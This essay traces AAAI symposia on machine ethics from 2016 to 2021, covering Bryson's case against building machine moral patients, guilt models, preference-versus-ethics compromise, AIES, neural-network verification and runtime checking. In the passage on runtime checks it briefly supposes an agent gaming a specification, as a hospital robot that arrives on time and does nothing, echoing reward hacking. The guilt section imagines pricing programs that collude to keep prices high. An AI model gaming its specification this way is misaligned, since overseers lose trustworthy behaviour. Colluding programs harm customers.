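AAAI's 2016 symposium *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents* lists 14 papers, most of them about how to give machines moral abilities. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016), Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, argued that AI experts should not recommend making machines moral subjects. An earlier version appeared in 2012, so the argument predates the 2015 Puerto Rico conference on AI safety.

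Bryson used two terms from philosophy. A moral agent is responsible for what it does, and a moral patient is something to which others have obligations. With animals and people, we can only ask what we owe to a being that already exists. With machines, we also decide what to build. Bryson assumed that a moral system should be coherent and should change existing norms as little as possible, and argued as follows:

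1. A moral action requires a choice between options, a society that prefers one of them, and an agent that can recognise the preferred option and act on that knowledge.
2. Programmers can already make machines that recognise socially acceptable actions. To treat a machine as acting of its own volition, though, we would have to make its decisions so obscure that we could control it only by punishing it.
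3. Making a machine responsible would let its makers and operators escape blame. Citizens might blame a robot for needless deaths in a war, for example, instead of a politician.
4. Making a machine that suffers, fears extinction or craves status would create a victim for no good reason. Designers can leave those motives out.

Bryson concluded, "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to." The argument's main strength is that it does not depend on knowing whether machines are conscious. If designers can avoid creating a possible victim without giving up much, they have a reason to do so before anyone settles that question.

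Bryson answered two objections. The first was that people who mistreat humanlike robots may go on to mistreat humans. Bryson replied that robots should not look like something that deserves empathy, and that owners should be able to find out how their robots work. Bryson had helped to write both rules into the Principles of Robotics that a British research council adopted in 2011. The second objection was that high intelligence may be impossible without pain and social ambition. Bryson saw no evidence for this, and said that if it proved true, society should stop and legislate before going further.

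The argument's weakest premise is that "we have perfect control over when and how a robot is created". Developers decide whether to train a system, but they do not choose every property it gains from training, and they have no agreed test for suffering. Bryson wrote that no existing AI system suffered, but offered no way to test that claim. The argument also leaves open how to treat a machine that can suffer if someone builds one. It works better as advice to designers than as a complete account of what people could owe machines.

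In "Guilt for Non-Humans", Pereira, Han and colleagues (2016) proposed giving artificial agents a counterpart of guilt. Waser had proposed built-in guilt in 2014, but Pereira's group modelled its effects with evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies become more common in a population. The same four researchers set out a full model in 2017, in "Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems".

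In that model, two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each guilt-prone agent counts its own transgressions. When the count reaches a threshold, the agent has to relieve its guilt, for example by punishing itself, and this lowers its score.

Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and its partner gains 3. An agent that defects keeps its point, but if guilt then takes away 2, it does better to cooperate. Two such agents earn 2 points each per round, while two agents that never cooperate earn nothing. But when a cooperating agent meets one without guilt, the guiltless agent gains 3 points and the other loses 1, so guiltless agents spread. Pereira and colleagues found this result when agents relieved their guilt regardless of what their partners did. Cooperation could survive when agents relieved their guilt only if partners that had also defected did the same.

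The result is most useful where agents with different owners deal with one another, because no single designer can make them all cooperate. A company that controls all its robots can program them to cooperate. Guilt makes agents follow a norm, but someone still has to choose a good norm. The model treats every failure to cooperate as a transgression, even though cooperation is sometimes wrong. For example, two pricing programs that cooperate to keep prices high benefit each other but harm their customers.

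Bryson's paper offers a direct alternative to guilt, in which a robot that judges its own performance to be poor needs only to take fewer risks and ask for repairs. The two proposals are close, because guilt implemented as a counter and a threshold involves no suffering. The remaining dispute is about responsibility, since an apologetic robot might win people's cooperation but also draw blame away from its maker.

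### Value alignment enters the symposia

The spring 2017 symposium Artificial Intelligence for the Social Good was about how people can use AI to help with social problems. That topic has little bearing on whether a machine's own choices are acceptable.

The March 2018 symposium *AI and Society: Ethics, Safety and Trustworthiness in Intelligent Agents* returned to the subject of how machines make choices. In their call, published by AAAI, Rossi, Walsh and Brent Venable of Tulane University listed value alignment and moral decision making alongside unemployment and military agents. They said they wanted to bring a scientific approach to the "multitude of opinions" on these subjects. Some topics, such as "autonomous agents in commerce and other domains", match the list for the February 2016 workshop word for word. Unlike in 2016, there is a documented path from the FLI-supported workshop to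 a symposium.

dblp's *AAAI Spring Symposia 2018* (2018) lists 16 papers. Rzepka and Araki, who had written for the 2005 symposium, contributed one on context in moral decisions. Waser and David Kelley described an "emotion-driven" moral mind, now with "value alignment" in the title. Stefania Costantini and colleagues proposed checking ethical agents while they run, an idea closer to the verification work of the following years.

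Rossi and Venable also wrote "Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making" with Andrea Loreggia and Nicholas Mattei. They proposed representing both a person's preferences and a set of ethical priorities as CP-nets, which can express preferences that depend on circumstances ("if I take the main road, I prefer to drive fast"). A program can then measure how far apart the two are. If the distance is small, the person gets their first choice. If it is large, the program moves down the person's list until it finds an option close enough to the most ethical one.

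Take a driver who can go past a school or round the ring road, quickly or slowly. For simplicity, treat both sets of preferences as complete rankings:

| Rank | Driver | Ethical priorities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | School, fast | Ring road, fast |
| 2 | School, slow | Ring road, slow |
| 3 | Ring road, fast | School, slow |
| 4 | Ring road, slow | School, fast |

The rankings disagree on five of the six possible pairs, so the program looks for a compromise. If it accepts any option within two places of the ethically best one, it rejects the driver's first choice and selects the second, which is to drive slowly past the school.

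The method makes the conflict between preferences and ethics explicit, so a user can see why the program overruled their choice. But counting disagreements ignores how serious each one is. Another driver might share the ethical ranking except for putting "school, fast" first. That driver disagrees on only three pairs, so a program that tolerates three disagreements would allow the most dangerous option. Designers also have to supply the ethical ranking and both limits, so they still make the hardest moral decisions.

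### AIES and the symposia

The first AIES conference met in New Orleans from 1 to 3 February 2018, just before AAAI's main conference. Kuipers and Mattei reviewed it in the issue of the AI Matters newsletter that opens with the *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018). Registration sold out at over 300 people, several times the size of a symposium. The four program chairs were Jason Furman for AI and jobs, Gary Marchant for AI and law, Huw Price for AI and philosophy, and Rossi for AI. The conference opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence, which Venable organised and moderated.

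Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT gave the first invited talk, on the Moral Machine. In this online game, 3 million people made 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot save everyone. Kuipers and Mattei reported that the speakers presented the results as describing people's attitudes, but that readers kept treating them as instructions for cars. Bryson had warned against the same inference from what people believe to what is right.

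The Stanford symposium met with 16 papers less than eight weeks after the new conference. The conference could have drawn ethics papers away from the symposia, because it offered a larger audience and AAAI's selection rules counted against a subject with its own conference. The paper by Loreggia and colleagues appears under the same title in both programmes, so at least one group used both meetings. AAAI also accepted a symposium called Implementing AI Ethics for spring 2021.

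The authors' names show little sign of a migration either. Of everyone who wrote for the 2016 symposium, only Kuipers had a paper among the 32 in AIES's main sessions. That comparison is weak evidence, because the ethics symposia had no stable group of authors for AIES to draw away. Only Bendel wrote for both the 2016 and 2018 symposia. AIES looks more like a successor to the AAAI workshop, which had the same name and many of the same organisers. Settling the question would require submission records or authors' accounts of where they chose to send their work.

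AIES has since become a large conference with its own dates. The eighth took place in Madrid from 20 to 22 October 2025, and its proceedings fill three issues and 2,944 pages (AAAI, *Archives*). Mattei and Emanuelle Burton, who had both written for the 2016 workshop and the 2018 symposium, were two of the three editors. AIhub's *What's on the programme at #AIES2025?* (2025) lists a keynote on gender-based violence carried out through technology and a panel on competing visions of AI governance. AAAI scheduled the ninth conference for Malmö, Sweden, from 12 to 14 October 2026. AIES's call, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), describes AI systems as infrastructure that shapes government, work and the production of knowledge, a broader subject than the question Indurkhya and Stojanov asked in 2016 about how to give a single machine a moral sense.

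## Verification and putting ethics into practice, 2019 to 2021

AAAI held a symposium on formal verification, the attempt to prove that a system meets its specification, in March 2014. This was well before *AI Magazine* published the Future of Life Institute's research priorities, which also listed verification.

The 2014 meeting dealt with systems that include a person, such as a pilot working with an autopilot. A proof about such a system is a proof about a model of it, and that model has to describe how the person behaves. Speakers at a panel called "Modeling Hurts" described how long models take to build and how limited they are, but all agreed that good, if flawed, models were necessary. According to Jain and colleagues, the papers showed that researchers still had fundamental work to do before they could usefully model people and machines interacting. Researchers also had no efficient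 way to combine several kinds of model into a better one.

The symposium's organisers considered it unacceptable to simplify the person as either an infallible oracle or a disturbance that the machine should reject. For example, a proof that assumes the pilot always responds correctly to an alarm does not cover a pilot who misses it. If the model instead lets the pilot do anything, hardly any design will pass, and the proof does not account for a pilot who notices a problem the instruments did not detect.

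### Proving something about a neural network

In 2019, Clark Barrett of Stanford and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London chaired Verification of Neural Networks, in the same week as a symposium on human awareness. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that a training process sets from examples. People may not understand why the weights work, but they can read all of them. A verifier can therefore examine the network itself instead of someone's guess about how it behaves, which removes much of the modelling problem of 2014.

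AAAI explained on the website for its symposium *Verification of Neural Networks (VNN19)* that researchers were publishing results in separate communities, including formal verification, security and AI, and that the meeting should bring them together. The programme lists 18 contributed talks and two invited ones.

The basic problem is easy to state. Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The verifier must prove that f(x) is in Y for every x in X, or find a counterexample, an input in X whose output is outside Y. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, write this as a condition on the input, "pre", and a condition on the output, "post":

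for all x and y, if pre(x) and y = f(x), then post(y).

For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph, and Y might contain every output that labels the photograph correctly. X contains too many images to test one by one.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the difficulty. Let x be any number from 0 to 1, and let

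y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x),

where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. The task is to prove that y is never more than 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.5 because the method bounds the two units separately. The first ReLU reaches 1 only when x = 1 and the second only when x = 0, so y never comes near 2.

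Splitting the input range at 0.5 solves the problem:

| Range of x | ReLU(2x − 1) | ReLU(1 − 2x) | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 1 | y ≤ 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | y ≤ 1 |

The two halves cover the whole range, so y ≤ 1 everywhere, which proves the property. If the property had been y ≤ 0.9, the verifier could have found the counterexample x = 0, which gives y = 1.

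### Why the cost grows

The split works because every ReLU stays either on or off within each half. Between 0 and 0.5, the first unit is off, so it outputs 0, and the second is on, so it passes its input through unchanged. The network in that half is therefore the straight line y = 1 − 2x.

With n units that can each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider, which is 4 for two units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Splitting the inputs has a similar problem. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 boxes, but a small colour image can have 3,072 inputs, which would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

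A cleverer method can avoid much of this work, but probably not in every case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes test problems that show why. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester made them from logic puzzles in which the task is to decide whether any choice of true or false for v variables satisfies c conditions. The corresponding network has v inputs and c + 2v hidden units. If every input is 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only when the inputs satisfy all the conditions. The second output is positive if any input lies between 0 and 1, which lets the verifier reject that input.

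A verifier that could quickly check every such network could also quickly solve every such puzzle, which no known method can do. Sälzer and Lange published the general result in a 2021 paper, which *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) cites. The 2021 paper's title describes the problem as NP-complete, meaning as hard as these puzzles, "even for the simplest neural networks".

In practice, tools use tighter bounds to reduce splitting. In the small example, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 when z lies between −1 and 1. Substituting 2x − 1 for z gives an upper bound of x for the first unit, and substituting 1 − 2x gives 1 − x for the second. These bounds add to 1, which proves the property without any split. They succeed where intervals fail because they are formulas in x, so they preserve the connection between the two units.

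### How far the tools reach

Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University presented a survey of such methods on the first morning of the 2019 symposium. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) found that the methods draw on reachability analysis, optimisation and search in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. In the small example, reachability analysis finds a range that contains every value y can take, optimisation looks for the largest y, and search divides the range of x into cases. Liu and colleagues also wrote simple teaching versions of existing methods and compared them on benchmark problems.

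Leofante and colleagues report that the first attempts to verify neural networks, around 2010, handled networks with tens of units, and that by 2017 one tool could handle about 1,800 ReLU units. But most tools accepted only certain kinds of network, and researchers had no standard set of problems for comparing tools. In the symposium's last session, participants planned a shared collection of problems in a standard format, and Barrett and Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa agreed to lead the work.

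VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, began the next year. Its format for stating properties, VNN-LIB, started as a subset of SMT-LIB, which the symposium's participants had taken as their model. Taylor Johnson, one of the competition's organisers, had coauthored two of the 2019 talks, and Huan Zhang, who advises the team that won in 2026, had coauthored another. The symposium probably helped to start the competition, though shared people and formats do not prove it.

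*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, on 16 regular benchmarks. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks containing 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like those above with splitting. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

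The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but the 94% figure doesn't measure a tool's chance of verifying any given network of that size. Researchers who propose benchmarks also set the time limits, and the competing teams vote on which benchmarks to include in the regular track. Many of the problems are also fairly easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries bounds without splitting, solved 1,551 problems (46%).

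Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran a harder test on six image classifiers, all trained to be easier to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image to prove that no small change would alter a correct label. It ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images. Widening a network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3% in one comparison but made almost no difference in another.

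The guarantees in Kaulen's test are also narrow. One network classified 84% of the test images correctly. For 66%, the tool could prove that the label stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57% correctly, and the tool could prove that the label stayed correct for 35%.

Verification tools can contain mistakes. In the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they do not yet require a proof that another program can check. Checking counterexamples can also be unreliable because computers round numbers. In 2025 the organisers found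 that some inputs broke a property on one machine but not on another.

### Turning a rule into something a program can check

Proving that a network has a property is useful only if the property matters. Baldini and colleagues report that participants in 2019 valued robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer, partly because it was often hard to say what else a network should do. But a robust network can still be wrong, and if it mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, it will make the same mistake on similar images.

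Participants also wanted to verify whole systems, such as a car together with the network that steers it. This raises part of the 2014 modelling problem again, because a proof about the car's movements needs a model of the car and the road. A proof, like a test, may also stop applying if the network keeps learning.

One response is to check the system while it runs. At the 2018 symposium on ethics, safety and trustworthiness, Costantini, De Gasperis and colleagues proposed this for agents that are supposed to follow ethical rules (*Trustworthiness and Safety for Intelligent Ethical Logical Agents via Interval Temporal Logic*). Such an agent should not cause unexpected harm, and it should do what people expect of it, at least for its most important goals, even when something malfunctions.

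The method builds on *Runtime Self-Checking via Temporal (Meta-)Axioms for Assurance of Logical Agent Systems* (Costantini and De Gasperis, 2014). Designers write rules in a temporal logic, which can express what must happen and when, and the agent checks them at a frequency the designers choose. Costantini (2024) explained that certification before release is not enough because agents change their beliefs as they run and, in an open system, other agents can join or leave at any time.

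Suppose a hospital wants its robot not to keep patients waiting too long. A program cannot check "too long", so the designers might write:

whenever a patient calls at time t, the robot reaches the bedside by t + 300 seconds.

If the robot checks this rule once a minute, it may detect a missed deadline up to a minute late. More frequent checks find problems sooner but use more computing time. For a rule such as "never give a patient the wrong drug", the robot has to check its plan before acting, because even an immediate check afterwards is too late.

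The harder problem is deciding, before any of this, that 300 seconds is acceptable and that reaching the bedside counts as help. A robot that arrives on time and does nothing obeys the rule. Dewey describes the same weakness in reward design, where a system can score well without doing what its designers wanted. Deciding what counts is even harder for a rule such as "respect the patient's dignity", because no sensor measures dignity. Run-time checks can show that an agent broke a precise rule, but not that the rule captured the moral concern behind it.

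### Ethics as a job for organisations

AAAI's call for the spring 2021 symposium Implementing AI Ethics included the question "When are ethical systems expressible in algorithmic form?" It also listed the question of which methods could verify that a system's behaviour had become more ethical. Other questions were about people and institutions: how to ensure that developers act ethically, what difficulties organisations face, and which policies would have to change.

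The organisers' backgrounds were similarly mixed. Virginia Dignum came from Umeå University, Graham Finlay and Vivek Nallur from University College Dublin, Kay Firth-Butterfield from the World Economic Forum, and Anand Rao from the consulting firm PwC. The sixth organiser, Steven Greidinger, founded the company Timely Data Science.

Other researchers had already called for this shift to practice. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, wrote that the debate had focused much more on principles such as justice and autonomy than on how to apply them. They sorted the available tools by stage of development to help developers choose between them. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Implementing Ethics in AI*, studied several healthcare AI projects because they found research on practical methods still lacking. Neither was a symposium paper, but both show that the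 organisers were responding to a recognised gap.

The symposium met online for 26 hours over three days. Adler, Amato and colleagues published the organisers' account, which describes twelve opening sessions on subjects from automated moral reasoning to certification. The participants then drew up three agendas:

- **Research:** formally verifiable systems, ways to handle trade-offs between values, and better models of how technology and society interact.
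- **Policy:** forms of regulation from self-governance to "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and global bodies to monitor national efforts.
- **Corporate:** governance, training for staff and customers, development tools, and shared benchmarks.

Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen, who took part, gave a more critical account in AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021). Some sessions ran separately for American and European time zones, so many participants rarely met. Companies could agree on guidelines without implementing them at every level or applying them to the AI systems they bought. Vocabulary also caused trouble, because "transparency" could mean a property of an algorithm, a value in society, or how much information a regulator can inspect.

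Joanna Bryson opened the symposium by arguing that the terms "trust" and "responsibility" apply only to people. When shoppers rely on the date on a milk carton, they are trusting the system of certification and quality control behind it, not the carton. Participants in the 2013 and 2014 trust symposia had looked for ways to match a person's trust to a machine's abilities. In Bryson's view, organisers should look instead at the institutions behind the machine. The two approaches can be combined, since an operator still has to decide when to rely on a particular robot, whoever certified it.

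Very little of the research presented in 2021 is publicly available. The organisers had asked applicants for short briefs instead of full papers, and neither they nor Slavkovik named any of the papers presented. Slavkovik expected a special issue of extended abstracts, but the organisers mentioned no proceedings. The chairs of three other symposia that week did say where theirs had appeared or would appear. Without the papers, readers cannot check the design or findings of any study. The surviving accounts are good evidence of what participants wanted to work on, but not of whether any method made a system more ethical.

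At Waser's symposium in March 2014, "implementing" had meant programmers building safe motives into a self-improving machine that did not yet exist. Participants proposed tying the machine to human emotions and values, perhaps through a consensus gathered from the web, or limiting it to safe behaviour. In 2021, organisations were already using AI systems, and much of the work of implementing ethics fell to managers, buyers and regulators.

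According to Adler and colleagues, some participants in 2021 were still building systems that themselves reason about ethics, for use in robots and vehicles. Others wanted to add ethical analysis to software that manages salespeople, helps set budgets or fights corruption. Their methods included logic, probability and game theory, as in much of the earlier work on machine ethics.

A company can adopt the organisational approach at once, without waiting for anyone to solve moral reasoning. But it can also appoint an ethics board, train its staff and publish its principles without changing what its software does. To test whether these measures work, researchers would have to compare how systems behave with and without them. That would require a precise statement of what counts as acceptable behaviour, which Costantini's agents and the neural-network verifiers also depend on.
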